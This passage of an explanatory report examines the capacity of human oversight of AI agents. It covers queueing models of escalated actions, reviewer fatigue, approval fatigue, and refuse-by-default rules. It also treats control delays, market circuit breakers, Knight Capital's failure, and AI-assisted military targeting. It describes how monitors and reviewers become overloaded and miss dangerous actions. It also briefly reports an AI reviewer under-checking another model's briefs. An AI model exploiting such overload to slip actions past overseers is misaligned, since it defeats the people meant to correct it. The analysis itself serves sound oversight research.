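With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, as in the entropy model, a better AI system saves time but doesn't reduce the number of defects that get through. The no-looking threshold therefore doesn't depend on measuring effort by entropy.

Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust by having an AI model review short briefs, written by another AI model, against company filings. When the reviewer was told the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it was told one-tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer tended to check either everything or nothing, switching near the point where the costs in its instructions broke even. An AI model given explicit costs may follow them more closely than a person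 would.

Raising the stakes lowers the threshold much more in the entropy model than in the search model. Doubling M from 5 to 10 divides it by about 150 in the entropy model, while doubling c from 600 to 1,200 minutes halves it in the search model. The models can also prioritize different agents. The entropy model's solution was to examine payments and ignore notices. But if a defect takes equally long to find in either and repairs take no time, the search model ranks the agents by expected loss, which is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 for a payment and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for a notice. If the time spent on a search is valued between those two figures, the reviewer should examine the notices and approve every payment unseen.

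## What happens when reviewers receive more cases than they can examine?

A review team can answer some cases too late even when it has enough time for all of them. The five reviewers in the earlier example have a utilisation of only 0.8, but cases arrive irregularly, and sometimes they have to wait because all five reviewers are busy. No case would wait if one arrived exactly every 30 seconds and every review took exactly two minutes.

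*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a design for software that checks AI agents' actions against rules as the agents work, blocking some actions and escalating others to people. Besanson uses queueing theory to calculate how long escalated actions wait for review, and argues that escalation is useful only if the expected wait is shorter than the action's reversibility window, the time during which it can still be undone. If the wait is longer, a person is formally in the loop but can't prevent the harm.

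### How long cases wait

In Besanson's model, cases arrive independently of one another at an average rate of λ an hour from all agents together. There are c reviewers, each of whom completes an average of μ cases an hour. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are very long. Queueing theorists call this an M/M/c queue. The average wait before a review starts is

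W = P_wait / (cμ − λ),

where P_wait is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. The Erlang C formula, originally developed for telephone exchanges, gives this probability:

P_wait = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), with B = (a^c/c!) / (1 − ρ).

Here a = λ/μ is the average number of busy reviewers, and ρ = a/c is the utilisation.

In the example, each agent escalates 0.6 cases an hour, so 200 agents escalate 120. Each reviewer can complete 30 an hour, so a is 4. B is then 8.53/0.2 = 42.67, and the other terms in the denominator add up to 34.33. The probability of waiting is 42.67/77 = 0.554, and the average wait is 0.554/(150 − 120) hours, or about 1.1 minutes. Other numbers of agents give:

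| Agents | Cases an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.40 | 6% | 2 seconds |
| 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 24% | 14 seconds |
| 200 | 120 | 0.80 | 55% | 1.1 minutes |
| 220 | 132 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.4 minutes |
| 240 | 144 | 0.96 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 245 | 147 | 0.98 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 250 | 150 | 1.00 | – | No steady state |

With 250 agents, utilisation reaches one and the backlog grows without limit.

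Waits rise steeply before that point because reviewers can't use idle time in the morning to examine cases that arrive in the afternoon. A backlog shrinks only at the rate of the team's spare capacity, cμ − λ. With 200 agents, the team can complete 30 more cases an hour than arrive, so it clears a backlog of ten cases in about 20 minutes. Adding 40 agents increases the load by a fifth but cuts spare capacity by four-fifths, to six cases an hour. Clearing the same backlog then takes about 100 minutes, and another burst will probably come before the reviewers have finished.

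For the same reason, a little extra capacity can shorten waits a great deal. With 240 agents, a sixth reviewer would reduce the average wait from nine minutes to about 52 seconds.

The model's assumptions can make its predicted waits too long or too short. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average waits would be about half as long. The model also assumes that cases arrive independently, but agents that share software may all run into trouble together, which would make the waits longer. Suppose a database fails and all 200 agents escalate an extra case at once. Since the team has spare capacity for only 30 cases an hour, it would need about 6 hours and 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

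### Refusing by default

SARC requires software to refuse an action if no reviewer can answer within the reversibility window. In Besanson's example, an agent must get a manager's approval before placing an order of €50,000 or more, and the software refuses the order if no answer comes within ten minutes. Approving unanswered requests instead would make escalation useless when reviewers are overloaded.

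Besanson compares the average wait with the window, which can understate how many cases miss it. With 240 agents, the average wait of nine minutes is shorter than a ten-minute window. But the probability of waiting longer than t hours is P_wait × e^(−(cμ−λ)t), so about 33% of cases (0.90 × e^(−1)) would still be waiting when the window closed, and the review itself also takes time.

Refusals shorten the queue, however, because a refused case no longer delays the cases behind it. Suppose the software refuses every case that no reviewer has started within ten minutes. Under the same assumptions about arrivals and reviews, it would refuse about 2% of cases with 240 agents, 3.5% with 250 and 17% with 300. The queue can no longer grow without limit, but with 300 agents, reviewers never read about 30 of the 180 cases that arrive each hour.

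Many of those 30 actions may be legitimate. If one escalated action in ten is bad, the software blocks about 27 good actions an hour to stop three bad ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In an invented example, Besanson counts blocking a valid action as one unit of harm and missing a violation as 100. With these values, refusing an unread action does less expected harm than allowing it if the chance that it is bad is more than 1 in 101 (about 1%).

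But refusing by default can be unsafe. An agent may be asking for permission to close a leaking valve or cancel a fraudulent payment, and refusing would let the harm continue. The default should therefore depend on what happens if nobody acts.

Besanson also suggests hiring more reviewers, blocking a whole class of actions, or tightening the escalation rule so that cases reach people earlier. Besanson notes elsewhere that a tighter rule increases the number of escalations, so this last option could make the problem worse. It helps only if the extra time for each case outweighs the longer queue.

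Besanson's simulation compares ways of enforcing rules on 1,000 purchase orders. SARC escalates about 160 of them, which take 16 hours of reviewer time at six minutes each. The simulation has two reviewers with a utilisation of about 0.42, which implies an average wait of only 1.3 minutes. It therefore doesn't test an overloaded team and provides little evidence about one near capacity.

### When more escalation makes oversight worse

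In the queue model, a reviewer's hundredth decision is as reliable as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead assumes that reviewers become less reliable as they examine more cases. The probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th review, where it stays. Each of the five reviewers in the earlier example receives 24 cases an hour, so by this formula they would begin to tire after about an hour and reach the minimum after about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

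Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files. Many are deliberately difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 are dangerous, meaning they need approval or should be blocked. Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk, and a language model scores the rest. The software escalates every action that scores above a chosen threshold. A dangerous action can pass because the software doesn't escalate it or because a tired reviewer approves it.

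| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first rises with the escalation rate and then falls. With C = 25, escalating every action lets through 57% of dangerous actions, compared with 42% when 64% of actions are escalated.

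In the model, escalating more cases does harm only because harmless cases tire the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Tiredness alone wouldn't make it harmful. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so every additional review increases the total chance of catching one. If the software couldn't tell harmless actions from dangerous ones at all, escalating everything would be the best policy.

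If the software could instead remove exactly the 42 safe actions, the formula implies that 37% of dangerous actions would pass when C is 25. Escalating all 125 actions in random order would let through about 52% of them. This is lower than Turan's 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions in Turan's sequence tended to come late, when the reviewer was tired.

The simulation had no human participants, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including its slope and 20% minimum, rather than fitting it to measurements. The curve doesn't account for breaks or recovery, so 100 reviews over a week tire a reviewer as much as 100 in an afternoon. Turan also assumed that fresh reviewers never make mistakes, and therefore treats the percentages of dangerous actions that pass as lower bounds. Because of these assumptions, the 64% figure is not a recommendation for a real team.

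Turan chose the labels that define which actions are dangerous. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Real reviewers might agree more or less often than these simulated ones.

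### How people behave when they have too little time

Reviewers who fall behind can also spend less time on each case. With 300 agents, the five reviewers could keep up by cutting the average review from 120 seconds to just under 100. The backlog would stop growing, so a manager who watched only the queue might not notice that the reviews had become less thorough.

US patent examiners provide evidence of what happens when people have less time for each decision. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts an examiner's hours per application by about 10% to 15%, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*, and examiners at the top have about half as long as those at the bottom. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracked individual examiners to see how their decisions changed with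 the time allowed.

Examiners with less time granted more patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that, in data covering 1.4 million applications, examiners at grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

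The rules of patent examination help explain why examiners with less time approve more applications. An application counts as valid unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it, so an examiner who runs out of time has to approve it. SARC refuses unanswered requests by default, so a shortage of time would lead to more refusals instead.

A higher grant rate doesn't by itself prove that the additional patents are invalid. Frakes and Wasserman also assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average. Promoted examiners have more experience, which could itself change their decisions, but following the same person through several promotions does remove permanent differences between examiners. Patent examiners work for hours on each application, so the effect may be a different size in reviews that take two minutes.

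Evidence about people who supervise AI agents is less precise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before starting an agent, planning the task with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents in real time, and most never actively looked at an agent's reasoning as it worked. One developer said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast".

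The amount of review also depended on the work. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system that other people relied on. Others who were building prototypes let agents work almost without restrictions. Developers using an unfamiliar programming language or code library sometimes trusted the agent because they couldn't judge its work themselves.

Corrections added to the load, because developers who asked an agent to fix a mistake often felt they had to review all its code again in case it might have changed other parts. Such returns can quickly use up the spare capacity in a queue. If one in five reviewed cases came back for another full review, the 120 new cases an hour in the earlier example would become 120/(1 − 0.2) = 150 reviews an hour. The five reviewers would then reach their limit with only 200 agents.

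The interviews don't show that heavy workloads caused developers to miss mistakes. The researchers didn't measure errors, and some developers may have looked less closely because checking a reliable agent no longer seemed worth the effort. The developers also gave agents mostly small tasks, which need less watching. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the researchers' company, and all 17 used agents regularly, so others might supervise agents differently.

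*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the habit of approving agents' requests without close attention. Teams that monitor computer networks or hospital patients have similar problems with alerts. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. If lack of time was the only reason, the teams received about three times as many alerts as they could handle, a utilisation of about three. Such a team has to ignore most alerts, whether or not it has a policy for choosing which ones.

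Conklin and colleagues also argue that a reviewer's capacity varies. Their example is a submarine technician who must watch for cyberattacks while operating the combat systems. During an emergency, the technician has less time for alerts even if the number of alerts stays the same. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's workload from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and sending fewer low-value alerts when the workload is high. They haven't yet tested whether these data predict how well people review alerts.

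### What does Article 14 require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The current text, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

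- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

Article 14 sets no maximum caseload, minimum review time or maximum waiting time. Besanson argues that a system whose reviewers regularly answer too late doesn't meet the requirement of effective oversight. This is a reasonable interpretation, since people can't override a decision if they see it only after its effects are irreversible. But Besanson acknowledges that following SARC doesn't prove legal compliance.

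Article 14 has a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it. Unconfirmed identifications are therefore refused by default, and the number of reviews doubles. If every case in the earlier example needed two separate two-minute reviews, the load would rise from 240 to 480 minutes an hour, above the team's capacity of 300. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

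As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply, because the European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Commission, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain high-risk areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts and toys.

Even then, Article 14 may not cover many AI agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, for example, but not one that orders stock for a shop.

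## What can people control when machines decide faster than people react?

An error that doubles every second grows about a billionfold in 30 seconds, since 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824. If a person takes 30 seconds to react, a one-penny mistake will have grown to about £10.7 million.

More information doesn't make up for delay. By the data-rate theorem, little more than one bit a second is enough to keep an error that doubles every second within bounds, if each correction takes effect within the same second. Now suppose the overseer's readings are exact but 30 seconds old by the time the correction takes effect. The disturbances of the past 30 seconds have then all been growing uncorrected. Their sum (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³⁰) gives a range of possible errors about two billion times as wide as the range of one second's disturbances. Without the delay, the same readings would keep the error within that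 narrower range.

### Correcting from old readings

Engineers often describe a growing error with the equation

x′ = ax + u,

where x is the size of the error, x′ its rate of change, a its growth rate and u the correction. Without a correction, the error doubles every 0.69/a seconds. Under proportional feedback, the correction is a fixed multiple k of the measured error. If the measurement is τ seconds old, u(t) = −k × x(t − τ).

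The strength k has to be greater than a, because otherwise the error grows faster than the correction removes it. But k can't be too large either. When an error is shrinking, an old reading makes it look bigger than it is, so a strong correction overshoots. As long as the error changes smoothly, the old reading is roughly x − τx′. Putting this into the equation gives

x′ = ax − k(x − τx′), or (1 − kτ)x′ = (a − k)x.

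When k is greater than a, the right side pushes the error towards zero only if 1 − kτ is positive, so k must be less than 1/τ. A value of k can lie between a and 1/τ only if **aτ is below 1**. The exact analysis allows somewhat larger values of k, but the limit on the delay is the same.

In terms of doubling times, the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 of them. As it approaches that limit, the range of strengths that work shrinks:

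| Delay, in doubling times | Strengths that work, as multiples of the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 to 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.7 |
| 1.25 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1.44 or more | None |

An overseer with a delay of 30 seconds can therefore use proportional feedback only on errors that take more than about 21 seconds to double. If reviewers need two minutes, the errors must take more than about 83 seconds to double. An overseer close to the limit also has to know the growth rate quite precisely, and is unlikely to know it that well for a fleet of AI agents.

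### Predicting the present

An overseer who knows how the system behaves can do better by working out the present error from the old reading. Suppose an error doubles every second and the latest reading, £5, is three seconds old. Without intervention, the error would now be £40. But the overseer removed £10 one second ago, and that £10 would have doubled to £20 by now. The present error is therefore £20, so the overseer corrects for £20 instead of £5.

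A controller that makes this calculation is called a predictor. It multiplies the old reading by e^(aτ), the growth during the delay, and subtracts the effect of every correction made since that reading. If the prediction is right, the correction responds to the present error, so the equation becomes x′ = (a − k)x. The error then shrinks for any k greater than a, however long the delay.

The prediction leaves out disturbances that are too recent to appear in the reading. If a new £1 error arose two seconds ago, the true error in the example is £24. In general, a disturbance grows by a factor of e^(aτ) before the overseer can respond to it. If it doubles 30 times in that period, the factor is again about a billion. So a predictor can stop an error from growing forever, but the error may become enormous first.

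Small mistakes in estimating the growth rate also compound. If the overseer underestimates the rate by 1%, the predicted error after 30 doublings is about 19% too low, and a correction based on that prediction leaves the same share of the actual error in place.

### Prices that move in under a second

Financial markets were among the first places where machines acted on each other's decisions faster than people could follow. Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched millisecond records of US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme movements that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They describe an abrupt change from mixed trading by people and machines to an all-machine phase, with frequent crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds. People following a moving target with a joystick lag about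 a quarter of a second behind it, and a trader would need more time to work out what was happening and choose a response.

Market data can also arrive late. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots the delay between when trades happen on individual exchanges and when they show up in system-wide reports. Successive trades sometimes appear in the reports all at once, so anyone relying on the reports sees an earlier state of the market.

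These events were too short for people to intervene, but their duration doesn't show what caused them. Johnson and colleagues attribute them to interactions between trading programs. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared events from different years and found that liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers, was the dominant factor. Both explanations could be partly right, since programs can withdraw their offers within milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues also point out that markets have no real-time controller, so regulators have to limit the damage through trading rules set in advance.

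### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour. According to the official report on this "flash crash", by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a program sold about 35,000 E-minis, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment, the Chicago exchange's software automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds.

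CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that E-minis stopped falling at the pause and then rallied. The stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME Group had an interest in praising its own software, this was only one event, and buyers might have returned without the pause. But the comparison is unusually close, because the two markets had moved almost in tandem until then.

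It's less clear that the pause worked by giving people time to think. Five seconds is very long for a trading program but hardly enough for a person to notice the halt and decide what to do. More likely, the pause interrupted the automatic selling while new buy orders arrived. *The Flash Crash*, which used detailed trading records for the E-mini, found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, did not cause the crash. The large but brief imbalance between sellers and buyers ended when longer-term investors began buying.

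Longer halts do give people time. After the crash, US exchanges introduced automatic five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose prices changed too quickly. During a pause, traders could submit and cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. Market-wide rules, as summarised on the legal site JD Supra in 2020, stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before 3:25 p.m., and again if the fall reaches 13% before that time. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, called such halts "deep breath mechanisms" in his statement on the preliminary findings about the flash crash.

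In the condition aτ < 1, a halt leaves the human delay τ unchanged and brings the growth rate a close to zero for a few minutes. People can then take 15 minutes to understand the problem without the error growing, at least in the halted market. Prices can keep falling wherever trading continues, as they did in 2010.

An automatic halt can also be late. On 9 March 2020, the market-wide halt started 4 minutes and 13 seconds after the market opened, according to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, by the stock exchange IEX. The official index used the previous closing price for every stock that had not yet traded. IEX calculates that an index based on current prices would have triggered the halt one second after the open.

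### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People can fail to stop a fast machine even when they have much longer than a few seconds, as happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that no longer worked properly. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the number of shares a customer wanted, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the old code. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete.

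In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, an average of roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old function, but nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop trading. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the limit in less than a second.

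Knight relied entirely on people to notice problems on its monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy, so the figures were inaccurate just when staff needed them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the old function run on those servers too.

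The staff took far longer to find the cause than to notice that something was wrong, so their reaction time in the narrow sense wasn't the main problem. They didn't need to know the cause to stop the trading, and an automatic limit would have stopped it without a diagnosis.

### A thousand targets in a day

Military targeting raises the same question about speed, with far graver consequences. In the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources, suggests targets and helps personnel plan strikes.

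A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. We can infer almost nothing from that average about how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because reviews can run in parallel. The number under way at any moment equals the number started per hour times the hours each takes. The same 86-second average could result from six-hour reviews, with about 250 in progress at once, or from ten-second reviews. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but that figure covers all users, not just those who check targets.

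Much of the review may also have taken place before the war. Former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) say that the military compiles lists of fixed targets over many years, that military lawyers scrutinize them, and that people normally check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, is more worried, saying in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence. Neither account includes measured review times.

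The dispute centres on a strike that hit an elementary school in Minab on the first day and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor reports that US officials cited in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, Torpey (2026) attributes the claim of over-reliance to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, whom Bloomberg interviewed. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

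Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed people instead of AI. Analysts had missed public information about the school, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Some people could have failed to update the record, and others could then have trusted the software's output too much to check it, even if the software worked as intended. But without the Pentagon's findings, nobody outside the investigation can say how much each failure contributed.

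### Fast inner loops and slow outer loops

Engineers usually handle human delay by dividing control between two loops. Software runs a fast inner loop that reacts to each event, and people run a slow outer loop in which they set the software's goals and limits, check the results and make changes. Sheridan and Ferrell's robot arm in space worked this way. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that someone can lose control at a lower level and still have it at a higher one. For example, a broker's managers can't choose each order, but they can limit how much the firm can lose.

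A limit on the rate of damage helps because it stops errors from growing exponentially. Suppose software lets a company's agents pay out no more than £100 a second in total, and people need 30 seconds to stop them. The most the company can lose before anyone intervenes is

£100 × 30 = £3,000,

however fast the underlying error grows. Without the limit, the penny error at the start reached £10.7 million in the same time. The company can also work backwards from the loss it can bear. If people need two minutes to react, the limit has to be £25 a second to keep the loss to £3,000.

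The limit has to cover all the agents together, since 200 agents with separate limits of £100 a second could lose £20,000 a second. US rules required something similar of brokers when Knight's software failed. According to the SEC, a broker must have controls that block orders exceeding preset financial thresholds, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The thresholds belong to the inner loop and the reviews to the outer loop. Knight had no automatic firm-wide threshold, and its reviews didn't reveal the gap.

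Knight could have corrected this earlier through its outer loop. In October 2011, one of its systems mistakenly used test data in live trading, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but didn't broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

The two-loop design fails when a single action can do irreversible harm. A cap on losses works for payments because a company can survive losing £3,000, but no comparable cap makes a mistaken missile strike acceptable, and stopping the next strike doesn't undo the first. A person then has to judge the action before it happens, so either the machine waits or people do the slow part of the work in advance. Target lists take the second approach. They allow quick strikes after careful review, but only if the facts that people reviewed are still true.

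The design also fails when limits go out of date faster than people revise them. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site in Minab had changed but the intelligence record had not been properly updated. Suppose, in an invented example, that each of 1,000 listed sites has a 1% chance of changing its use in any year. If nobody has checked the list for five years, about 49 entries are wrong. Faster software doesn't create more wrong entries, but it can act on all 49 in one day, before anyone learns from the first mistake. Torpey reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. If that information took six hours to reach the people choosing targets, about 250 more strikes would take place in the meantime, at an average of 42 an hour.

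Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The outer loop can't improve unless someone checks the results, but those checks come too late for the people harmed by the first error. Protecting them requires someone to recheck the facts beforehand.

AI agents make this harder because the agents can change too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act tacitly relies on a system's risks staying fairly stable after deployment, an assumption that fits poorly with agents that adapt. One remedy would be to give every approval an expiry date, so that the software stops acting on any record or permission that nobody has renewed. With yearly checks, the average number of wrong entries in the example list would never exceed about ten. But people would have to recheck 1,000 sites a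 year, and if the facts changed every week, they would have to recheck them far more often or accept that the software would leave most of its work undone.

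## How soon does growing AI activity exceed review capacity?

The five reviewers in the earlier example spend 240 of their combined 300 minutes each hour on reviews, so their load can grow by 25% before it fills all their time. If the load doubles every year, it will reach that point in about four months. Naito (2026) develops this calculation in *Flow-by-Flow* for institutions such as patent offices, courts and academic journals, where generative AI lets people submit far more than before.

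### Compound load, linear capacity

In Naito's model, the oversight load W is the number of items that need review in a period, V, times the reviewer time that each item needs, L. Growth in the two multiplies. If V rises by 20% a year and L by 10%, the load rises by 32%, because 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. With a yearly growth rate g, the load after t years is

W(t) = W₀(1 + g)ᵗ.

Capacity grows linearly, as it would if an institution hired the same number of people every year:

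C(t) = C₀(1 + at).

The initial slack, s = C₀/W₀, is one divided by utilisation, or 1.25 for the five reviewers. Naito proves that if s is above one and g is positive, load overtakes capacity in finite time, however large s and a are.

The proof compares logarithms. Load exceeds capacity exactly when

f(t) = t ln(1 + g) − ln s − ln(1 + at)

is positive. At the start, f equals −ln s, which is negative. After that, the first term grows in proportion to time, while ln(1 + at) grows more and more slowly, so f eventually becomes positive. Its graph never bends downwards, because its second derivative, a²/(1 + at)², is never negative. A curve that starts below zero and never bends downwards can't return to zero after crossing it, so load stays above capacity from then on.

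If the staff is fixed, a is zero and the load exceeds capacity after ln s / ln(1 + g) years. For the five reviewers and a load that doubles yearly, this is ln 1.25 / ln 2 = 0.32 years, or just under four months. Hiring one more reviewer every year would delay this by about six weeks.

The load can still take many years to exceed review capacity. If it grew by 10% a year and the team hired one reviewer a year, utilisation would fall from 80% to 64% over the first five and a half years, then rise to 100% after almost 19 years. For much of that time, a manager looking at the figures would see no reason to worry.

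### What more reviewers buy

With a fixed staff, each doubling of capacity buys one doubling time of the load. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load has the same effect as multiplying capacity by 20, and buys 11.4 years. For teams that start with the load of the earlier example, the formula gives:

| Growth in load per year | Doubling time | 5 reviewers reach their limit after | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
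|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.3 years | 9.6 years | 34 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 10 months | 3.5 years | 12 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 4 months | 16 months | 4.6 years |

Even these times are optimistic, because cases start to wait too long well before utilisation reaches one.

Slowing growth multiplies the remaining time instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Naito calculates that halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, and concludes that lasting improvement has to come from slower growth. That is right over the long run, but a team near its limit gains little this way because it has little time left to multiply. At 30% growth, the five reviewers have ten months. Cutting growth to 15% would gain them another nine months, while doubling the staff would gain 2.6 years. This cut in growth would gain more time than doubling the staff only if capacity started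 at more than about 2.2 times the load.

### Can capacity compound too?

Compound growth will exceed review capacity if it lasts long enough to use up the spare capacity, even though it must eventually slow. The five reviewers reach that point once their load has grown by 25%. An institution with 20 times the capacity it needs is safe unless its load doubles more than four times, so it has much better reason to hope that growth will slow first.

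AI tools might also make capacity compound. If capacity grows by a share h each year, load overtakes it only if g is greater than h, and the crossing comes after

ln s / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

years. With a load that doubles yearly and tools that raise the reviewers' output by 50% a year, the five reviewers last about nine months. If their output doubled every year as well, they would never fall behind.

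Naito doubts that tools can achieve this, arguing that they speed reviewers up only by a bounded factor and that, where a person is accountable for errors, someone must also check the AI checker. The bounded factor is an assumption, and the models that produce more submissions may also produce better tools for reviewing them. People can check the AI checker by auditing a sample of its work. For a threshold of 0.43%, Lijo's formula requires about 700 error-free audits, whether the checker handles ten thousand cases or ten million.

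Sampling helps less if the number of failures matters more than their share, as Naito argues it does where errors cause severe harm. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%. If volume doubles, the agency has to halve the error rate to keep the number of failures constant. Showing that it has done so takes twice as many audits, so the auditing load grows as fast as the volume.

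### How fast is the load growing?

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Growth therefore averaged about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Some fields grew much faster. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, notes that submissions in its AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, or by at least 145% a year. Moderators specialise, so those in quieter fields can't simply take over the extra papers.

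Other evidence is harder to turn into a growth rate. Naito cites Japan's patent office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but the figure covers only one month. Naito also cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%. These were one-time jumps, but Naito considers it plausible, though not established, that they would add 10% to 27% a year to total volume while adoption spreads.

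All these figures count items, not the time each one takes to review. Naito suspects that this time is growing too, because a reviewer who doesn't know where a passage came from must work out whether it is a measurement, an inference or a guess. But Naito has no measurements of this effect and treats its size as unknown.

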